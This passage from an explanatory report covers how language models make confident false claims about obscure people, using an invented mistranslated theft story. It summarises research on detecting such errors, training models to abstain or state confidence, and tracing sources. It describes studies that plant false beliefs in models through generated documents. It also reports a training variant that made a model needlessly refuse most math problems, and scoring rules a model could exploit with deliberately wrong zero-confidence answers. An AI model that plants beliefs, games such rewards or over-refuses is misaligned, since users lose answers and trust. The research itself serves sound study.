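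Only 16% of the model's errors were hard to detect. These were rarest for subjects with few Wikipedia page views, where nearly all the errors were guesses. This is encouraging for people like Oskala, because most false answers about them may be detectable. The study didn't plant any false text, so it doesn't show what happens when a model has little text about someone and that text is wrong.

Correct training text can also produce confident errors. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models on error-free text about 20,000 invented people and varied how strongly a surname predicted facts such as a birth city. Some error detectors worked well when surnames predicted nothing. They did much worse when a surname determined the fact 90% of the time, because the models confidently applied the pattern to people it didn't fit.

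The same researchers tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 on factual questions. Both models rated their confidence higher and gave more consistent answers when asked again if the names in the question and the answer appeared together more often in Wikipedia articles. For two smaller models, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions where these names appeared together most often. An accurate report that Oskala exposed a theft also puts her name next to the word "theft", so even a perfect translation could make a confident false accusation more likely.

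Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, found that models favor a fictional person whose name appeared more often with a fact in training, though the effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral 3 as in Llama 3.2. They also compared error detectors on questions that ask which of two scientists fits a description. Semantic entropy scored 0.53, close to chance. A method that removes influential words from the question and measures how the answer changes scored 0.79, and a program with access to full profiles of the scientists scored up to 0.99. Tong and colleagues argue that outside evidence is the most direct check when the model has learned something false. But on a trivia test where they class almost half of the errors as wrong knowledge, removing words scored 0.95 and comparing answers with evidence scored only 0.82. They did not trace any of those errors to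 false training text.

In the closest available test of the problem, *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained Llama 3.3 70B on false claims. For each claim, they used 40,000 generated documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. The researchers then applied a truth probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations to separate other true statements from false ones. The probe mostly rated the planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The main exceptions were absurd claims, such as a changed law of gravity.

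A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 planted falsehoods and 20 planted truths. This time the researchers trained probes to detect the planted falsehoods, and the probes caught most of them. They missed the most plausible ones, which were every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A false accusation against an unknown accountant is plausible and contradicts nothing else the model has learned, so it resembles the claims the probes missed.

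Slocum and colleagues also told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense, but it kept most of the planted beliefs. In a second model, Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning before each answer made almost no difference. A user who replies "Are you sure?" to a well-learned false claim may therefore get the same claim again, with supporting details.

A mistranslated local news story would produce far fewer than forty thousand varied documents. A model that has seen only three or four copies may learn the claim weakly and give different answers each time, so semantic entropy could still expose it. Slocum and colleagues tested truth probes and resistance to questioning, but not semantic entropy or the known-name directions. Researchers could plant false claims about invented people in one, ten or a thousand translated documents and measure how many it takes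 before each of those signals stops working.

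## How can models be trained to flag uncertain claims about people?

Developers can train a model to decline to answer questions it would probably get wrong, or to state how sure it is. In experiments on short factual questions, both kinds of training greatly reduce errors or overconfidence. Biographies are harder because one answer contains many claims, and the training can backfire when the reference answers contain the same mistake the model makes.

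### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues compare a language model that guesses to a student taking an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Even a random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, whereas "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to favor versions that guess.

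OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by correct answers therefore puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

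Pretraining makes guesses about little-known people especially likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting with error-free training text, that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, perhaps in an obituary, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to decline to answer, but a test that gives no credit for declining discourages this.

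### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and stating it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only if it is more than t confident. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. With t = 0.5 the penalty is only 1 point and the same model would expect 0.2, so it should answer. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2.)

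Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this kind of scoring on four leading models of late 2025. They gave each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without any scoring rule. They then added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores:

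| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's errors by about two-thirds, but a ranking by accuracy would still place all four models lower with it than without it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers they tried. At zero penalty, where abstaining has no benefit, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

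Stating the penalty for errors did not by itself make the models cautious enough. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard, all four had negative scores when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, and would have scored higher by declining every question.

Users also rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so the model needs a sensible default. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that GPT-4o, when given no explicit threshold, was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. That threshold might be reasonable for stating someone's birth year, but it is far too low for accusing them of theft.

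### Fine-tuning on "I am unsure"

The simplest method is to train a model on examples that include statements of uncertainty. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had a model answer every question in a training set and compared its answers with the reference answers. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples that gave the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

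If the model could not correctly say who reported the theft at the club in the invented Estonian story, its training example would be "Maret Oskala. I am unsure." When the trained model is in use, a program asks it after each answer whether it is sure.

The researchers compared LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters fine-tuned with the added phrases to the same models fine-tuned without them. They measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On short factual questions from subject areas outside the training data, the largest model scored 77.3, compared with 64.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. On multiple-choice exam questions from new subject areas, it scored 77.4, compared with 67.4. However, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the short factual questions, scoring 74.6 compared with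 78.1.

The largest model also refused at least 95% of the questions in three collections of unanswerable ones, which involved made-up concepts or contradicted common sense, while the ordinary fine-tuned model refused at most 12%. A question about a made-up concept may be easier to reject than one about a real but obscure accountant, so these rates probably overstate how well the method would work for people like Oskala.

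R-Tuning's flag has only two settings, so a claim with 55% confidence and one with 95% confidence may both be labeled "I am sure". This is a serious weakness when the claim concerns a crime.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers often score answers only as right or wrong. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong one. This is the penalty rule above with t = 0.5.

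Their training method compares each answer with the others the model wrote for the same question:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes two answers about Oskala, one with the false accusation and one that says "I don't know". Right-or-wrong scoring gives both −1, so training favors neither. Under the three-way reward, "I don't know" scores above the group's average and becomes more likely. If the other answer had been correct, "I don't know" would have scored below average and become less likely. The neutral reward therefore makes abstention more likely only on questions where the model's other answers are mostly wrong.

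Wei and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a set of factual questions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions when it could also read retrieved documents. The abstention rates are calculated from the other two columns:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
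| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| A version of R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as the original model and more correct ones. Compared with training on a right-or-wrong reward, it lowered the rate of wrong answers by 20.1 percentage points and the rate of correct answers by 3.7.

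Retrieved documents help models answer correctly. When Llama answered without them, TruthRL reduced its average share of wrong answers on four question sets from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its share of correct answers fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. The other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had a larger drop in correct answers, from 22.7% to 18.6%, but its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

Some CRAG questions name both possible answers, as in "Which is larger, A or B?", and models tend to hallucinate on them. TruthRL reduced wrong answers on these questions from 39.8% to 16.5%. This result is particularly relevant to reversed roles, because a question about whether Oskala reported the treasurer or the treasurer reported her has the same form.

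### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also learn to attach a number to its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, and used the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts.

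Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, its reward is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when right and −0.6² = −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 100%, its reward is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20. The average reward is highest when the model states 60%.

A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right receives an average reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward consisted only of the Brier term, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Some other scoring formulas have the same flaw even when the reward includes a point for correctness. With the logarithmic score, for example, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right receives about −0.31 on average,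 while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence receives 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For comparison, they trained the same model only on whether its answers were right.

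The main measure was calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. It was 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy was almost unchanged (63.0% and 62.1%). A prompt that told the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34, so the improvement came mainly from the reward.

### Newer methods and what laboratories disclose

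TruthRL builds one confidence threshold into the model during training, although users may want different thresholds for different questions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) trains a single model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, whereas an earlier method needed a separate model for each penalty. The paper reports competitive calibration and largely unchanged general abilities.

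*TIAR* (2026) adjusts abstention to the difficulty of the question, without a stated target. This is more convenient, but difficulty doesn't reliably indicate how much harm a wrong answer could do. A model may easily produce an answer about who reported whom, yet a wrong one could ruin somebody's reputation.

Other recent work changes what the model does when it is unsure. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models to explain what information is missing after they decline to answer, and *CalibraRL* (2026) uses confidence-based training for answers drawn from supplied documents. According to *KARL* (2026), methods that score a model's confidence but give it no explicit option to abstain often leave hallucination rates high.

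Laboratories have published less about what they do in their own products. OpenAI says that wrong answers are worse than abstentions, and that under its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, expressing uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, call this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse an error is. The ranking also doesn't show what reward OpenAI uses in training. Most of the TruthRL researchers work at Meta, but they tested the method on openly available models, so their paper is not evidence that Meta's chatbots use it.

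### Flagging one claim in a biography

R-Tuning, TruthRL and Damani and colleagues' method each attach one flag to one short answer, but a biography needs a flag for each doubtful claim. If a biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36%. Applying a threshold of t = 0.75 to the whole biography would therefore withhold it, even though 19 of the 20 claims are probably true.

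A warning about the whole text is not much better. A chatbot might write:

> Maret Oskala is an Estonian accountant. The treasurer of a local club reported her to the police for theft. Some of this information may be inaccurate.

The warning applies equally to her profession, which the model may know well, and to the accusation, which it may have backward. A better version states the firm claim plainly and attaches the doubt to the uncertain one:

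> Maret Oskala is an Estonian accountant. She was involved in a police report about a theft at a local club, but I am not sure whether she made the report or was accused in it.

With this version, the reader knows exactly what to check. But it still connects Oskala with a theft, and a reader who remembers only that connection may think badly of her. If the model's claim about her role is uncertain, it may be fairer to leave out the episode unless the user asked about it.

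The penalty rule can handle this if the threshold depends on how much harm a false claim could do. The following numbers are invented for illustration:

| Claim | Chance it is right | Threshold | Penalty if wrong | Expected score | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskala is an accountant | 97% | 75% | 3 | 0.88 | State it |
| She joined the club in 2014 | 60% | 75% | 3 | −0.60 | Say "in the 2010s", if it is surer of that |
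| The treasurer reported her for theft | 75% | 99% | 99 | −24 | Leave it out, or say that it does not know who reported whom |

Replacing a year with a decade is often better than adding "possibly", because the model may be confident of the decade. Kalai and colleagues similarly contrast "September 30" with "sometime in autumn". They also note that exact probabilities can sound absurd in ordinary prose, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

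The wording of an abstention matters too. If a model that doesn't know who made a report writes "It is not known who made the report," it is making a claim about the world that may be false. "I don't know who made the report" describes only the model's own ignorance. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) makes a similar distinction when grading answers, separating responses that call a question unanswerable for lack of information from those that simply decline to answer.

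Measuring confidence over a whole sentence can hide a doubtful name. *CalibraRL*, for instance, uses the average probability of the tokens in a response. If 13 tokens in a 15-token sentence each have a probability of 0.95 and the two that make up a name each have only 0.30, the average is 0.86. The sentence looks fairly safe although the model has very low confidence in the name.

Applying Damani and colleagues' reward to every claim and adding up the results would also encourage the model to add doubtful claims. A claim with a 20% chance of being right, stated with 20% confidence, earns 0.04 on average, so each one added would raise the expected total. The penalty rule avoids this because a claim below the threshold has a negative expected score.

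### Needless refusals

A model can avoid every false claim about people by refusing to discuss them, so training that rewards abstention can make it decline too often. In an extreme case, Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" for every training question that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. One model trained this way declined 91.3% of grade-school math problems and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right for the original model.

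TruthRL did not have this problem. Its model declined 2.7% of the math problems and got 84.6% right. But the result depends on the size of the reward for abstaining. When Wei and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.5, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, and correct answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%. Losing more correct answers than wrong ones is a bad trade for trivia, but it could be worthwhile for criminal accusations. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

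Training can also get stuck when the model answers "I don't know" on every attempt at a question. All the attempts then earn the same reward, so the model gets no signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse and proposes a fix.

Needless refusals most affect people with little text about them, since a cautious model will decline most questions about them. Oskala might prefer a refusal to a false accusation, but a local historian looking for the person who exposed the theft would not. A chatbot that can search the web could look for the report instead of just saying "I don't know".

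### Hedges that readers ignore or software removes

A hedge helps only if readers notice and act on it. The experiments above scored the models' answers automatically and did not test whether readers do. If a chatbot adds "may" or "reportedly" to every sentence, readers can't tell which claims are doubtful and will probably learn to ignore the words. The remedy is to train models to hedge rarely, and only where their confidence is low.

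Even a well-placed hedge such as "reportedly" can disappear later. If someone posts the hedged biography of Oskala online and another program summarizes or translates it, the new version may present the accusation as fact. Omitting a damaging claim avoids this risk.

### New topics and languages

Training on one kind of question doesn't guarantee accurate confidence estimates on another. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA model on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, science, math and common sense. Its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21, so its stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. A model trained only on right and wrong answers did much worse, at 0.46. On new topics, the HotpotQA model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. Such a model might assign 80% confidence to the claim that Oskala reported the treasurer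 and, on another attempt, 70% to the claim that the treasurer reported her.

Other results are more encouraging. Training with TruthRL on CRAG alone reduced wrong answers on three other question sets. Zhang and colleagues found that training on five datasets helped their model express doubt on a sixth, so broader training data can make the skill more general.

These experiments used English questions, so they don't show whether a model that hedges well in English would also do so in Estonian. It might not, because models share facts poorly between languages. A threshold that works in English could let through many more false claims in a language where the model knows less. A developer would have to measure calibration separately in each language, which is hardest in low-resource languages because reliable reference answers are scarce.

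### When the reference answer is wrong

All three training methods compare the model's answers with reference answers. If the reference answer comes from the mistranslated report about Oskala, it will contain the false claim that the treasurer accused her. TruthRL would then give +1 to a model that repeats that claim and −1 to one that answers correctly. R-Tuning would teach a model that repeats the claim to add "I am sure", and the confidence reward would push its stated confidence toward 100%.

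Scattered errors in the reference answers do less damage than errors the model shares. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong and a model always gives the true answer, it will match them 95% of the time and learn to state 95% confidence, which is only slightly too low. Shared errors could easily arise if the model's training data and the reference answers come from the same web pages. The model's internal signals are little help in detecting them, because a false claim it has learned well can produce signals similar to those of a true one.

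Wei and colleagues got similar results with three different judge models, which guards against the quirks of a single judge but not against a wrong reference answer. A variant of R-Tuning decides where the model should be unsure without using reference answers. The model is asked each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are marked as uncertain. This variant usually scored higher than the original method, but like semantic entropy, it misses false claims that the model repeats every time.

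Another option is to ask the person concerned. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on the researcher's own biography, using personal knowledge to decide which claims were false. The report also found that leading models could do much of the checking, scoring 0.93 out of 1 at identifying false claims that Monperrus had already found. Oskala could spot the reversed accusation immediately, even if every English page repeated it. But this approach needs each person's cooperation, and someone who really had been accused of theft would have a reason to deny it.

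## Can source information catch errors that a model's confidence misses?

Source information can catch these errors if someone can trace a claim to the text it came from. A model trained on a translation that reverses a story about the accountant Maret Oskala may repeat the error with full confidence, but the original Estonian article contradicts it. Developers can attach source information to training text, or a chatbot can look for sources when a user asks a question. Researchers have tested parts of both approaches, mostly on English text and invented facts.

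### Web addresses in the training text

The simplest source label is the web address, which most crawls already record. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a minimal version of such a label in 2024, again with invented biographies. One-eighth of the training text described a limited group of people, and the model trained on each fact about them 100 times. The rest was junk biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them.

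Junk text in the training data cut the amount of knowledge the model could store about the people in the useful biographies by a factor of 20. When the researchers put one special token at the start of every useful biography, the loss shrank to a factor of two, even though nobody told the model what the token meant. But the junk described different people and didn't contradict the useful biographies, so the experiment doesn't show that a source label helps a model choose between a true and a false report about the same person.

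Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7 on ten tests after 160 billion tokens. A model trained without site names averaged 55.7 after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7.

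Replacing each site's name with a random string gave the same 56.7. The benefit therefore seems to come from marking which documents belong together, rather than from familiar names like Wikipedia. A site that mass-produces translations would get its own marker, which might help a model separate its pages from better ones. But a newspaper's marker would be the same on one bad translation as on its thousands of good articles.

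In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023), models learned which random tags marked useful text, then made more use of text with those tags in later training. This is closer to the ability a model would need to use warnings about unreliable translations, although the tags were artificial.

### A "machine-translated" label

No known study has pretrained a general-purpose language model with labels on the translated documents in its training data, though suitable labels exist. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a web collection in which a classifier sorts documents by type and labels 3.3% of the English data "Machine Translated".

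In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used these labels to train a separate model on each type of text. The model trained only on text labeled as machine-translated was among the three worst, and it did worse than random guessing on a set of hard science questions. That is a reason to limit such text, but it doesn't show whether a label would help a model trained on all types of text.

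The nearest precedent comes from translation software. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes a system for low-resource languages whose developers put special tokens before machine-translated training examples. This improved the system's translations, and using a different token for each kind of artificial data helped more than using one token for all of them. A translation model may even learn the difference without a label in its input. *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that a French–English model correctly identified the original language of 83% of its training sentences.

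A yes-or-no label for machine translation may still be too weak. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed source information sped up pretraining, while coarse information made no noticeable difference. When Slocum and colleagues planted false claims in a model, they began each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The model could recognize the warning when asked about it, but the warning reduced belief only in the most outlandish claims. A "machine-translated" label is a milder warning, so it would presumably do less against a plausible accusation.

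Source labels can also hurt a model's performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in tests with artificial grammars, that training with source information made models worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short passage. This could affect questions about people, since many of them are short.

Somebody also has to know which documents to label. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on text written by language models, reports that people who assemble web-scale training data usually have the text but no record of where each document came from. Detectors can supply guesses, but they make many mistakes. The most useful label would be the address of the original article, which normally only the publisher can supply.

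### Models that name their sources

A model could also learn to cite the training document an answer came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from the first letters of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", and each fact appeared in only one document. They then trained the model to answer questions about half of the documents and cite the right identifier, and tested it on the other half.

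When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those correct answers, so it got both right for about 42% of the questions. Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer. A single identifier at the end also worked reasonably well, as long as the model wrote out the rest of the document before naming it.

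When a model confidently gives a false answer, a correct citation of the bad page would help because a reader could open the page and look for the original. Khalifa and colleagues did not include false or conflicting documents, so it is unclear how often a model would cite the page behind its false answer. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to Wikipedia, Common Crawl and scientific papers. They found that combining the model's own citations with retrieved ones made the model less sensitive to irrelevant search results.

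### Eight pages, one source

Suppose a chatbot searches the web and finds eight English pages stating that the treasurer reported Oskala for theft. Five have identical text and three are paraphrases, but all eight come from the same English translation of a single Estonian article.

Assume that both versions of the story seemed equally likely before the search, and that an independent source gets such a point right with probability r. If k independent sources agree, then

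odds that they are right = [r ÷ (1 − r)]ᵏ

With r = 90%, each independent source multiplies the odds by nine:

| How the chatbot counts the pages | Sources | Odds for the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Every page separately | 8 | 43,046,721 to 1 |
| Identical pages as one | 4 | 6,561 to 1 |
| All pages with the same original as one | 1 | 9 to 1 |

The last row counts the sources correctly, but the result still favors the false accusation. Correct counting removes the false certainty, but finding the mistake requires reading the original article. Once someone who reads Estonian finds that Oskala reported the treasurer, the eight pages no longer support the accusation, because they contained no information beyond that article. The article is still a single report by a local newspaper and could itself be wrong. A police record or another reporter's own account would be a second source.

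If eight different programs had translated the article separately, their agreement would be some evidence that they had translated the Estonian correctly, but not that the newspaper was right.

Shared mistakes can show that pages have a common origin. *Data Fusion* (2015), on combining conflicting databases, explains that accurate sources often agree without copying, but sources that share many false values have probably copied. If all eight pages misspell the club's name the same way, they probably come from the same translation.

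### Models that count copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether language models count copies as separate confirmations. They showed four models false claims about invented people, in reports from invented news outlets. Some prompts included a note that the reports were all versions of one story. These are the shares of false claims that the models accepted as true:

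| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and note | Three rewordings | Three rewordings and note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note consistently, and rewording the note weakened its effect. Since the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, the note didn't help them tell true from false, but it did make Gemini 2.5 Pro more cautious. When the researchers added "Unsure" as an option, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for every claim that came with the note, which is the sensible answer when the only source is unverified. Newer models may do better.

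A program can remove copied articles before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues' text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. A second test checked each article for names that were missing from an earlier, similar one. It separated the artificial rewordings from independent reports almost perfectly but recognized only 17% of the real articles that shared a source. Translations could be even harder to recognize, because a garbled name looks like a new person.

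Filtering out repeated reports still helped in a simulated news stream. When phi4 read only one report from each group of detected copies, the share of false claims it accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for copies and 14% for rewordings, but only to 34% for rewordings with invented details.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found a similar weakness in 13 open models. The models generally preferred a government source to a social media user when the two disagreed about an invented fact, but switched to the user's version if the same user stated it twice. Telling the models to ignore repetition was usually not enough to prevent this. Further training of one small model, together with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

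Models don't reliably ignore a source when told it is bad. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models shifted toward a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave its accuracy as 0%. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that adding a model's trust ratings of retrieved documents raised a truthfulness test score only from 85.03 to 85.19. It is safer to have a program enforce how sources are counted. For example, the system in *Grading the Narrators* (2026) gives a claim no extra credit when its sources share an earlier source.

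### Finding the original is not enough

A chatbot that retrieves both the Estonian article and its English mistranslation has enough information to notice the reversal, but it may still give the wrong answer. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a Wikipedia article in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali together with the English article on the same subject. They then asked the same question in each of the two languages.

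When the English article lacked the fact, the commercial models found it in the other article, regardless of the question's language. The researchers also used a language model to insert a conflicting fact into the English article. The commercial models' answers then strongly tended to match the article in the language of the question. An English speaker asking about Oskala would therefore tend to get the mistranslated version, and an Estonian speaker the correct one.

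Extra training reduced this gap by up to 61.5%. Ki and colleagues created the conflicts by changing names, numbers, dates and places, and did not test Estonian or real translation errors. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that models sometimes cite a document in English or in the user's language instead of a more relevant one. For claims about people, a better design would have the chatbot compare the two accounts and report the disagreement.

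These checks don't work if the original article is gone. A local newspaper may have closed or deleted its archive while the English copies stay online. An investigator could look for an archived copy or an independent account. If neither exists, the accusation rests on a single unchecked translation, and a chatbot should leave it out.

### The same question in two languages

Asking a model the same question in several languages can catch an error that consistent answers in one language would hide, and it requires no web search. A model that learned the false story from English pages and the true one from the Estonian article might give ten identical false answers in English and ten identical true ones in Estonian. Semantic entropy would be zero within each language but 0.69 across all 20 answers.

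*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled repeated answers from four models and found that their factual answers varied systematically with the language of the question.

Disagreement doesn't show which answer is right, and agreement can be misleading. If the model never trained on the Estonian article, it may repeat the English error in Estonian or guess in both languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that more accurate models automatically look more consistent. Its method for comparing two models or techniques therefore separates pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is correct. A chatbot answering a question about Oskala can't do this because it has no answer key.

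The comparison can also repeat the original mistake. If a program translates the Estonian answer into English before comparing it, and reverses the accountant and the treasurer again, the two answers will seem to agree. The same can happen when a second model compares a translated Wikipedia article with its source.

In a hypothetical example, a translation model reverses who did what to whom in 2% of sentences. If an independent checker misses a tenth of those errors, 0.2% of sentences remain wrong, but if the checker makes all the same errors, the full 2% remain. A checker from another developer may help, though models trained on the same bad translations can share their errors. A person who reads both languages needs to check any serious accusation.

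### Numbers instead of names

Wikidata gives each person it lists a number that is the same in every language. Ki and colleagues used these numbers to match Wikipedia articles across languages. If a page recorded such a number beside each name, the numbers would distinguish two people called Zhang Wei and show that two Russian spellings refer to the same actress.

This corrects the person's identity but not the claim about them. The false sentence about Oskala could include the correct number for both her and the treasurer and still reverse their roles. To catch that error, a database would have to record who reported whom and link to the original article.

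Most private people have no Wikidata entry, so people with the fewest other sources to correct a mistake are also the least likely to have an identifier. A publisher could assign its own numbers, but other sites would have to use the same ones. A public register of everyone named in local crime reports would also create privacy problems.

### Correcting a stored claim or blocking it

Once someone finds a false claim in a finished model, the developer can retrain the model on the correct version or block the claim when it appears in an answer. No known study directly compares the costs.

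Retraining a model to change a single claim takes a lot of compute. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on generated documents, the standard way to change a fact, takes a separate training run for each fact. Slocum and colleagues used 80,000 documents and web pages per claim, which would total 40 million tokens if each were 500 tokens long. Less text might be enough for a little-known person, but the extra training could also damage what the model has learned about other people.

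The same 2026 paper tests replacing separate training runs with a single run that teaches a model to treat any statement in a marked part of the prompt as if the model had learned it in pretraining. The results came close to those of separate runs on some evaluations and fell short on others. The researchers used false facts, but a developer could presumably supply corrections the same way. Each correction would require a line of text, which the system would have to insert whenever somebody asked about the person it concerned.

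The fastest option is for a developer to write a rule that blocks any answer connecting Oskala with a theft. The rule would have to run on every answer, and it could miss a misspelled name, an answer in Estonian or a reference to "the club's accountant". It would also block the true story that Oskala reported the theft, and it could block answers about someone else with the same name. The false claim would stay in the model, which is what the privacy group noyb objected to in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case.
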